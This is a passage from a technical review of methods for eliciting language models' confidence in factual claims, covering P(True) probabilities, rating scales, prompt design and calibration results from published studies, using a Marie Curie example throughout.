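Some sentences can't be judged true or false without context. A model that sees only "She won the prize in 1903" has to guess who "she" is. Surnames can be ambiguous too. "Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband" is true of Irène Joliot-Curie but false of her mother, Marie Curie, who shared the physics prize with her husband.

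There are two remedies. The splitter can replace every pronoun with a full name, which gives it one more chance to make a mistake, or the prompt can supply context. Zhao and colleagues add only the name of the person or thing the text is about. Zhang and colleagues supply the whole paragraph, and Yuan and colleagues supply both the question and the full answer.

Context can also help a model notice an error. If another sentence in the passage says that Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband, the claim about chemistry in the same year looks suspicious. But context can also make an error look correct. A model that has put the chemistry prize in 1903 may go on to write that the award recognised her discovery of radium, and the second sentence seems to confirm the first, although both come from the same mistake. Even without such a link, a false claim may look more believable among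 nine true ones. Zhang and colleagues seem to have a related risk in mind, since they include the context in their prompt with the instruction that "your judgment should not be limited to it", but this does not guarantee that the model will judge the sentence independently.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that a model's other claims can help or hinder it in correcting a claim. They had models correct the facts in an answer that the models had rated low, using the facts they had rated highly as reference material. GPT-4, judging from its own knowledge, rated 53% of Llama-2-13B's 418 revisions as improvements and 27% as changes for the worse. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, it rated only 7% of 207 revisions as improvements and 81% as changes for the worse. The experiment tested rewriting, so it doesn't measure how context affects ratings, but it suggests that treating the rest of a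 passage as evidence is risky, particularly if the model is weak.

Whether a user should include the surrounding passage depends on the text. Claims that contain full names and dates can be given to the model without it, which keeps the passage from influencing the verdict. In a dense argument full of "this" and "the latter", many claims would be impossible to judge without the context.

### Rating while writing

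Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to rate the sentences of a text in order. In one, free-form tagging, the model adds a rating from 0 to 10 after each sentence it writes. The ratings take almost no extra computation because they add only a few tokens to a text the model is writing anyway. The model can base each rating on everything written so far, but not on later sentences. The rating then stays in the model's context, so a low number could in principle affect what it writes next.

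Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It often failed to produce the requested format without fine-tuning, so they trained both models on it. Tagging had little effect on the text the trained Llama models wrote. Their answers averaged 131 to 134 words, compared with 134 for the original model, and their accuracy scores were 0.73 or 0.74, compared with 0.72.

Free-form tagging makes it hard to compare methods, because each model writes its own text, and some texts are easier to judge than others. Iterative tagging solves this by fixing the text in advance. The model receives the question and the first sentence and gives a rating. It then receives the second sentence along with the first and its rating, and continues in this way. The rating of sentence i is the most probable number given everything before it:

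cᵢ = the c that maximises p(c | question, s₁, c₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

In the experiments, the original model wrote the fixed text even when a trained version rated it, which is slightly different from the trained version rating its own sentences. On WildHallucinations, the trained Llama models reached rank correlations 0.02 to 0.08 higher with free-form tagging than with iterative tagging, but on PopQA the two methods performed almost the same. Because the two methods rated different texts, neither result shows whether rating during or after writing is better.

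To test whether models simply repeat their earlier ratings when they can see them, Zhang and colleagues hid those ratings, and the new ratings got worse. The rank correlation with the truth labels fell from 57.0 to 43.0 in one model and from 60.4 to 52.3 in another, on a scale where 100 is perfect. They attribute this to the earlier scores acting as anchors that let the model focus on the current sentence.

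This result has two qualifications. First, both models had been trained to rate sentences in texts where the earlier scores were visible. Hiding the scores gave them unfamiliar input, and that alone could have hurt their performance. Second, the version without scores, as the paper describes it, showed only the question, the preceding sentence and the current one, so from the third sentence on, the model would have lost part of the text as well as the scores.

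For untrained models, the evidence points the other way. The same paper tested the original Llama and Gemma models on three datasets of long answers. In all six cases, rank correlation was higher, by 0.04 to 0.13, when the model saw the whole paragraph and was asked about one sentence than when it rated the sentences in turn with earlier scores visible. The two set-ups differ in several respects, so hidden scores may not be the reason. Even so, these results give no reason to expect visible scores to help an untrained model.

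### Rating after the text is finished

When the text is complete, the model can rate its claims one by one or all together. Goren and colleagues do the latter. Their prompt gives the model the full list of claims from an answer and asks for a confidence score for each. For the Curie sentence, a prompt of this kind could read:

> Rate each statement from 0 (surely false) to 10 (surely true). Reply with one number per line.
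>
> 1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
> 2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
> 3. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903.

A batch prompt takes little compute and lets the model compare claims. If the list contains "Earhart was born in 1897" and "Earhart was born on July 24, 1897", the first should get at least as high a rating as the second, because it is true whenever the second is. A model that sees the claims separately could easily get this wrong. But each rating in a batch follows the previous ones, so a run of 9s may encourage another 9, and the model has less room to reason about each claim. Goren and colleagues avoid a similar problem when they check claims against Wikipedia to make truth labels. They check each claim separately, on the grounds that sharing evidence and reasoning across claims can make the verdicts worse.

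The designs differ greatly in the number of requests they need. For a text like the Faure biography, with six sentences and thirteen claims, the numbers would be:

| Design | What the model sees | Requests after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form tagging | The text so far and its ratings | 0 |
| One rating for the passage | The whole text | 1 |
| Iterative tagging | The text so far and its ratings | 6 |
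| Claims split, then rated together | The list of claims | 2 |
| Claims split, then rated one by one | One claim at a time | 14 |

A single request can also ask the model to split a text into claims and rate each one. Zhao and colleagues compared this with rating the claims one by one, using 7,407 claims from long texts by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, about a quarter of which were false. Across the two models and two datasets, the combined request gave an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58, barely above chance, while rating the claims one by one gave 0.64 to 0.68. Asking ten times whether each isolated claim was true or false gave 0.72 to 0.79, but this would take 130 requests for the Faure biography. The paper calls the combined request "in-line" confidence, but the model receives a finished text, so the result is not evidence about free-form tagging.

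Besides attention, the first two designs differ in their answer scales and instructions. The one-by-one prompt offers seven phrases, from "Certainly false (0%)" to "Certainly true (100%)". The combined prompt asks for a number from 0 to 1 and explains that 0 is for claims that are obviously wrong or hard for anyone to know, such as the exact population of an ordinary town. A model that followed this instruction would give true but obscure claims low scores, which would reduce the AUROC. The results are a good reason to avoid this combined prompt, but they don't show that rating claims together is a mistake.

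### Before and after an answer

A model can also state its confidence before it has written anything. Like P(IK), the probability that the model will answer correctly, such a rating depends only on the question, while a later one also depends on the answer:

before: P(correct | question)

after: P(correct | question, answer)

If the earlier model, which gives "physics" 0.7 and "chemistry" 0.3 as the field of Curie's 1903 prize, picks its answer at random with those probabilities, then before answering it should put its chance of being right at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This is a weighted average of the two confidences it could have afterwards.

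Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two in seven models, on short answers to questions about facts, logic and mathematics. The first prompt told the model not to solve the problem and asked for the chance that it could. The model then answered, and a second prompt asked for the chance that the answer was correct. These are the results for the two commercial models:

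| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

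On all three tasks, the five open models had a higher AUROC after answering than before, by 0.02 to 0.08. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so any one of them could be chance. But the AUROC rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic, which separated right from wrong answers better before answering. On factual questions, the kind closest to sentences in a biography, the average gain over the seven models was about 0.05.

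Kale set the models to choose the most probable token each time, so the question alone determined the answer. A model with perfect insight into itself could have predicted its answer and given the same confidence before and after answering. The gain therefore shows how much information a model gets from producing the answer, which may be why Claude's AUROC rose so much in mathematics, where it had been at chance beforehand. The prompts also differed in more than timing, since only the one given before the answer invited the model to think about the number of steps and what might go wrong.

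According to Kale, getting a confidence rating after an answer takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as getting one before it, because the model has to produce the answer first. The difference matters when a system is deciding whether to answer or search for sources instead, but much less when it is checking a long text that already exists. A rating given before the model writes a biography of Marie Curie could only apply to the subject as a whole, not to a particular sentence such as the one about her chemistry prize, because the model hasn't written it yet.

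## Asking true or false and reading the probability

The simplest question about a claim is whether it is true, and P(True) comes from the probabilities behind the model's one-word reply. To get it, a program shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true, runs the model for one step and reads the probabilities of the two answer words. It then divides:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

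Suppose the prompt asks whether the claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" is true or false, and the model gives "True" a probability of 0.27, "False" 0.63 and all other tokens a total of 0.10. The normalized P(True) is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30. Normalizing removes the 0.10, which reflects how the reply might begin (with "The", for instance) rather than whether the claim is true. If the prompt asks for yes or no, the formula is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

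A model's vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same word, such as "True", "true" and "True" with a space in front. The code behind *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the common variants before dividing. If 0.05 of the leftover probability in the example belongs to "false" in lower case, P(True) drops to 0.27 / 0.95, or 0.28.

Some researchers don't divide by the combined probability of the two answers. Mahaut and colleagues use the log probability of "Yes" alone, which gives every claim a low score if the model tends to open its replies with some other word. But dividing can hide the fact that the model gave both answers little probability, so the sum is worth checking before relying on the ratio. If "True" gets 0.006 and "False" 0.002, P(True) is 0.75, although the model put over 99% of its probability on other tokens.

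### Models that return only text

A user who cannot see a model's probabilities can estimate the probability of "True" by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the replies. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 ten times about each answer. Seven "True" replies out of ten would give an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is coarse because ten replies allow only eleven possible values, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.14 for p = 0.7 and n = 10.

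Calibration on short answers was poor, with an expected calibration error of 0.16 on trivia, 0.31 on science exam questions and 0.47 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Tian and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which raises each probability to a fitted power and renormalises, but the three errors changed by at most 0.005. The model probably gave the same verdict all ten times for most answers, which produces scores of exactly 0 or 1 that temperature scaling can't change.

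The cheapest option is to accept one verdict and lose all gradation. AUROC then reduces to an average of two shares:

AUROC = (share of true claims called true + share of false claims called false) / 2

In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), models answered Indian riddles and then judged whether their own answers were correct, replying yes or no. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 39% of the riddles right. It confirmed every right answer but rejected only 4.34% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.52. The probability it gave to "Yes" might have been lower for some wrong answers than for the right ones, but the yes-or-no replies don't show whether it was.

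### A published prompt, line by line

Zhang and colleagues used a true-or-false prompt a few lines long on sentences from long answers. They explain why they supply context, but readers have to infer the purpose of the other instructions from what could go wrong without them.

The prompt begins by asking whether a sentence is factually correct "based on real-world knowledge". Without this phrase, a model could instead judge whether the sentence is well written or fits the passage.

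Next, the prompt includes the surrounding paragraph to show what words like "she" refer to, and tells the model not to judge the sentence by that paragraph alone. If the model treated the paragraph as evidence, every sentence in it would count as supported simply because it appears there.

The model must then reply with only "True" or "False", which puts the verdict in the first token, where the program reads it. A separate instruction forbids explanations, which could push the verdict later and would use extra tokens. This instruction also prevents the model from working through the names and dates before answering.

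The context and the sentence come last, in that order, so the model has already read who "she" is when it reaches the sentence.

The prompt has no worked examples and no rule for sentences that are partly true, such as the one that gets Curie's birthplace right and her prize wrong. Across three datasets of long answers, the rank correlation between the scores and the truth labels was 0.16 to 0.23 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.25 to 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B-It. These correlations are weak, though the labels were grades from 0 to 10, which are a poor match for a true-or-false question.

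### A probable sentence and a probable verdict

P(True) is a token probability, but it is not the probability of the sentence. For a sentence s written in response to a prompt x, the two quantities are

probability of the sentence: p(s | x)

probability of the verdict: p("True" | s, question about s)

"Marie Curie's eldest sister was called Zofia" is true, but a model would give the sentence a low probability because few texts mention this fact and a passage about Curie could continue in many other ways. "Marie Curie discovered radioactivity" is false, because Henri Becquerel discovered it, but a model may well give it a high probability because it is a familiar kind of sentence. If asked whether each sentence is true, a well-informed model should give "True" a high probability for the first and a low one for the second.

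This works only if the model has learned that the misconception is false. If most of its training texts credit Curie with the discovery, the model may also call the claim true. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not distinguish between the truth and what people say.

### The experiments behind P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues worked at Anthropic with four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Apart from one brief test, the models had only been through pre-training. The first experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the larger models were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options and the model had only to name a letter. When "none of the above" replaced the last option, accuracy and calibration both suffered. This was a bad sign for self-judgement, which requires a model to judge an answer on its own merits and not just against its rivals.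 The researchers therefore turned to a format that presents one answer at a time. For the Curie example, it would read:

> Question: In which field did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize in 1903?
>
> Proposed Answer: Chemistry
>
> Is the proposed answer:
>
> (A) True
>
> (B) False
>
> The proposed answer is:

The score comes from the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". On human-written answers, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

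The models then judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, school maths problems, passages with a missing last word, and two sets of programming tasks. None of these tasks requires a paragraph of factual claims, so the results are not direct evidence of how well models judge sentences in long texts.

Judging their own answers was harder for the models. With a fixed prompt containing six handwritten examples, the largest model's P(True) noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated and often close to 0.5. Replacing the fixed prompt with twenty examples from the task at hand improved calibration but had little effect on AUROC. The fixed prompt was the first one the researchers tried, so a better one may exist.

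Showing the model several of its own answers helped more. The prompt listed five answers to the same question as "brainstormed ideas", and the model then judged whether one of them was true. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model must judge "James Monroe". Performance improved significantly on all the short-answer tasks but less on code and maths solutions. The model can also see from the list how often it gave each answer, so the method partly measures agreement between samples. It also needs extra samples, which a simple P(True) prompt does not.

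Self-judgement improved with model size on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. Their cross-tests support this. Models of every size found small models' answers easiest to judge, but large models still judged their own answers better than small models judged theirs. The Brier scores don't show this trend on some tasks, because a small model that gets nearly all the programming problems wrong can score well by always answering "False".

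Kadavath and colleagues mainly estimated P(IK), the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, with a trained predictor instead of a prompt. They added a small output layer to the model, collected 30 answers to each question and fine-tuned the whole model to predict how many would be right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on missing words and 0.62 on school maths. When the training data also included arithmetic, missing words and programming, but still no school maths, the AUROC on school maths rose to 0.75.

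P(IK) also changed with the evidence in the prompt. The model put its chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 at 18%. That estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Such a predictor might only be learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of equal size trained on different texts. On questions only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On questions only B answered correctly, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected what that particular model could answer, but the differences were small.

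### What changed with post-trained models

Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might work less well on models with further training. They tested an assistant trained on human preferences, which looked badly miscalibrated, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on three sets of questions largely corrected this. For a two-way choice, a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and 99 to the power 0.4 is about 6.3, so the corrected probability is 0.86. Like other rescaling, this improves calibration but not separation.

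*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) confirmed the loss of calibration in newer models. It compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on a multiple-choice exam, and the post-trained versions were more accurate but worse calibrated. The comparison used the probabilities of answer letters, not P(True).

Post-training can still help a model separate true statements from false ones. Mahaut and colleagues tested four pairs of Falcon and Mistral models, each with a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on short single-fact statements, half of them false. In every pair, the probability of "Yes" separated the two kinds of statement better in the instruction-tuned model. A base model may have learned the fact but handle the question badly.

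In other studies of post-trained models, P(True) did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), many models gave their answers to science questions a P(True) near 1.0, and the scores had no meaningful relation to correctness. The paper attributes this to token probabilities collapsing towards the extremes. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models on short answers about tables. Yet the studies described earlier found 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.82 for Qwen3-8B, also on short answers. Because results vary this much, a good result for one model and task does not reliably predict the result for another.

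Scores seem to crowd near 1 partly because they are rounded. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 both round to 1.00, but their log odds are 6.9 and 11.5. For ranking claims, it is safer to keep the log odds, because the order may still carry information.

### Biographies judged without evidence

In *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues tested a true-or-false question on claims from long texts. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked every claim against Wikipedia. A language model then received each claim followed by "True or False?" and nothing else. This was a baseline for methods that also supplied Wikipedia passages. When ChatGPT was the judge, the shares of claims it accepted were:

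| Writer of the biographies | Human annotators | ChatGPT, no evidence | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Only the middle row shows a model judging its own claims. ChatGPT accepted 90% of its own claims, 32 percentage points more than the annotators did. When judging without evidence, it also rated its own biographies above those of PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine, while the annotators preferred PerplexityAI's.

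The close match in the last row is misleading. Min and colleagues also measured how well each judge found the unsupported claims, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that are flagged. On PerplexityAI's biographies, ChatGPT without evidence scored 0.25, no better than random labels (0.26). It also scored 0.25 on its own biographies, compared with 0.45 for random labels and 0.80 for ChatGPT with passages. Together with the shares in the table, these scores imply that ChatGPT without evidence caught roughly one in six of its own unsupported claims.

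This result is limited evidence about P(True) today, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 is an old model and Min and colleagues had only its verdicts, not its probabilities. Some of the claims ChatGPT accepted may also have been true but missing from Wikipedia.

A model that lacks a fact can guess from other cues in the claim. A smaller judge, based on LLaMA 7B, accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of the name, although Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect.

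Min and colleagues also tried turning each claim into an open question and comparing the model's answer with the claim. This did worse because the questions were often vague. When asked about Oboh's job, the model correctly answered "Vice President", but the comparison treated this as evidence against the true claim that he is an architect.

### Labels, biases and replies that break the format

The choice of answer words can greatly affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on school maths problems with "True or False" and then with "Yes or No". Accuracy fell from 76% to 49% in one question format and from 77% to 62% in another. When the prompt told the model to solve the problem first, changing the words no longer lowered accuracy. Such an instruction may be less useful for facts that can't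 be worked out step by step, such as a birthplace.

Changing the answer labels doesn't always fix poor accuracy. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 80 questions about causes, all of which had an affirmative correct answer. The model's accuracy stayed below 40% whether the labels were yes and no, true and false, their Chinese equivalents, or the letters A and B.

Models can also favour one answer letter over another, which biases the "(A) True (B) False" format. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that Mixtral chose A for 70% of English sentence pairs, although A and B were equally often correct. On Chinese pairs, Qwen2 chose A only 36% of the time. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that small models prefer A because many English sentences begin with the word "A". When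 the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which is an even more common first word, the small models favoured "I".

Asking twice, with the letters swapped, and averaging the log odds of "true" cancels out any constant bias toward one letter. If the two orders give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.79.

Models may also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the claim. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, and found that yes-or-no wording significantly changed their answers in English, German and Polish. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Separately, a model may become more confident in a claim just because the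 prompt states it.

A fixed leaning toward one answer is fairly easy to correct. The user puts an empty or meaningless text in place of the claim, notes the odds of "True", and divides the odds for every real claim by that number. If the meaningless text gets 0.8 (odds of 4) and a claim gets 0.9 (odds of 9), the corrected odds are 2.25 and the corrected P(True) is 0.69. Dividing all the odds by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the claims, so a fixed leaning harms calibration and bare true-or-false verdicts but doesn't affect AUROC.

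Finally, some models may begin their reply with formatting marks, such as the asterisks for bold type, or with a token that starts their reasoning, instead of the requested word. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, proposes searching backwards from the end of the reply for the first token that matches "true" or "false" and reading the probabilities there. This rule can fail, for example by finding "true" in a reply that ends "so the claim is not true".

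The probability also means something different for a reasoning model, which has usually settled on an answer before it writes its verdict. The probability of that verdict is therefore likely to be close to 1, even if another run would have reached the opposite conclusion. Averaging the probability of "true" over several runs would make the score reflect this variation, but the model would have to generate its reasoning each time.

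## Asking for a number or a phrase on a scale

Unlike P(True), a rating requires neither access to the model's probabilities nor many repeated replies. The model writes a number such as 8 out of 10, or a phrase such as "highly likely", and a program reads it from the text. But the model generates the number token by token, like any other text, and models write some numbers much more often than others.

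Nearly all the controlled evidence on rating scales comes from short answers to questions. The experiments in this section used short answers unless I mention sentences or claims from long texts.

### From trained ratings to prompted ones

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a model to put its confidence into words. They left open whether a model could do this without special training, and in 2023 two groups tried prompting alone.

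Tian and colleagues tested five chat assistants, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. In their one-step design, the model gives an answer and a probability in the same reply. In the two-step design, it answers first and then gets a second message asking for the probability. The model can also list several guesses with a probability for each, in which case the program keeps the most probable one. A last design replaces the number with a phrase from a fixed list. These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5:

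| Design | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, one guess | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| One step, four guesses | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Two steps, one guess | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Two steps, four guesses | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| One step, phrase | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The one-step ratings had lower errors than sampling agreement on all three sets of questions, which was a surprise at the time. The result is less encouraging for checking finished text, because a model rating a sentence it has already written is in the same position as a model in the two-step design with one guess, the worst of the rating designs in the table. That design's errors were close to those from counting ten true-or-false verdicts by the same model (0.16, 0.31 and 0.47).

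Listing four guesses mainly improved calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured accuracy when a user keeps only the highest-rated answers, averaged over all the shares of answers the user could keep. Asking for four guesses instead of one raised this average from 0.74 to 0.76 on the science questions but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.46 on TruthfulQA. The extra guesses seem to have lowered the ratings to a more realistic level without making them much more useful for identifying wrong answers.

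Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked four models for a percentage on eight sets of questions, covering arithmetic, common sense, law and business ethics among other subjects. The averages were:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

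On school maths problems, most ratings were multiples of five between 80 and 100, but far fewer than 80% of the answers with those ratings were right. GPT-4 had a much lower calibration error than the others, partly because it answered more questions correctly. Even GPT-4, the best of these models, was poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63.

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, a 2024 benchmark, concluded that some prompts produce well-calibrated ratings, but that reliability depends strongly on how the question is asked.

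### What each part of a rating prompt does

Zhang and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10 for sentences in long texts. An illustrative prompt with the same scale could read:

> How likely is it that everything in the sentence below is true? Judge by real-world knowledge.
>
> Reply with one whole number from 0 to 10 and nothing else. 0 means the sentence is certainly false, 5 means it is as likely to be true as false, and 10 means it is certainly true.
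>
> Sentence: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903.

**"How likely"** asks for the probability that a statement is true. Many prompts ask for "confidence" or "certainty" instead, which can mislead because a model can also be certain that a statement is false. A model that has learned that Curie's 1903 prize was for physics might reply 10 out of 10 when asked how certain it is about a sentence that names a different field. This problem rarely arises in question answering, where the model rates an answer it has just chosen.

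**"Everything in the sentence"** asks for a low rating if any part is false, not for the share that is right.

**"One whole number"** makes the reply easy for a program to parse. When Dai and Wang left out the word "integer" in pilot tests, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90".

**"And nothing else"** rules out explanations, as the true-or-false prompt did. This may make answers much less accurate if the model has no hidden reasoning, because it can't work through the question before answering.

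**The labelled points** define what the numbers mean. Dai and Wang labelled the bottom of every scale "no confidence at all" and the top "absolute certainty". The lower label does not match the scoring, which treats a rating of 0 as a probability of 0. A blind guess among four options warrants no confidence, yet it will be right a quarter of the time. The mismatch can be larger for a single sentence, which may well be true even if the model has no information about it. Labelling the middle of the scale gives the model a suitable reply for that case.

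The prompt has no worked examples. Examples could show the model that low ratings are acceptable, but the model might also copy their numbers, so examples with mostly high ratings could make overconfidence worse. In the P(True) experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, twenty examples improved calibration but did little to improve separation.

### Crowding on round numbers

Dai and Wang ran the most detailed study of the scale itself. They gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 1,319 school maths problems and the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA. Each model had to answer and rate its answer in one reply, and the researchers changed only the range of the scale. With the usual range of 0 to 100, the ratings were:

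| Model | Most common rating | Share of all ratings | Share correct at that rating | Share of the top three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |

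Although the scale has 101 values, each model used only 15 to 28 of them. Smaller models' ratings may be even more concentrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, gave near-maximum ratings over 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

A rating of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On the exam, 83% of the answers it rated 100 were right, compared with about 80% of those it rated lower and 82% of all its answers.

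Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because these are common in their training text. For two open models, they looked at the five most probable tokens at the start of the rating. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92% and 94% of the probability. Even with random sampling at a temperature of 1, where a model draws its tokens according to their full probabilities, 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the exam were multiples of five.

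Some of the study's other numbers are hard to reconcile. Dai and Wang report an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but according to their exam figures, 62% of its wrong answers had a rating of 100. A wrong answer with that rating can at best tie with a right one. If a tie counts as half, the AUROC on the exam cannot exceed about 0.59, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.64 on each of the other two tasks. The maths scores, 78% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also strangely low, since Xiong and colleagues had measured 80% for GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark three years earlier. Some right answers may have counted as wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were. Neither problem affects the finding about crowding, which depends only on how often each number appeared.

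### Is a scale from 0 to 20 better?

The study's main recommendation is to replace the 0–100 scale with one from 0 to 20. It compares five step sizes using meta-d′, which measures how far apart the ratings of right and wrong answers lie, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which the paper calls metacognitive efficiency. For this comparison, Dai and Wang added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average ratios were:

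| Scale | Average efficiency ratio | Ratings above the 0.9 cut-off | Ratings above the 0.95 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

All seven models had a higher ratio on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2's ratio was 0.95 on the 0–20 scale and 0.92 on the 0–100 scale, and the gap stayed at 0.03 when the researchers changed the temperature, told the model to act as a calibrated forecaster, or reversed the labels so that low numbers meant certainty.

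The gain is small for GPT-5.2, whose meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92. Under the bell-curve model behind the measure, a cut-off that lets through 30% of the wrong answers would let through 90.6% of the right answers on the old scale and 91.9% on the new one.

The shorter scale may help because it has only five multiples of five, so a model must use less familiar numbers to express a confidence between 75% and 100%. On the exam, multiples of five fell from 94% to 61% of GPT-5.2's ratings. The entropy of its ratings rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three ratings used equally often to about seven.

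But the last two columns of the table, which follow from the definition of the cut-offs, show why the comparison is not quite fair. Dai and Wang apply the cut-offs after rescaling every range to 0 to 1, so the number of ratings that count as high depends on the scale. GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95 out of 100, is high at the first cut-off. On a scale from 0 to 10 the model cannot give 9.5, so it must give either 9, which counts as low, or 10, which counts as high. The position of the cut-off would not matter if the ratings followed two smooth bell curves of equal width, but they are crowded onto three values, so it can matter a great deal.

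AUROC uses no cut-off and would be a better test, but the paper reports it only for the 0–100 scale. The paper does report calibration errors for every step size. These also favour 0–20 (0.05 instead of 0.08 for GPT-5.2, and 0.11 instead of 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but they don't measure separation.

None of the three tasks involved checking a sentence, and Dai and Wang acknowledge that their result may not extend to open-ended text. A developer who asks a model to rate sentences can try 0–20 at no extra cost, but should compare it with 0–10 on labelled sentences of the same kind before switching.

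### Shifted and odd ranges

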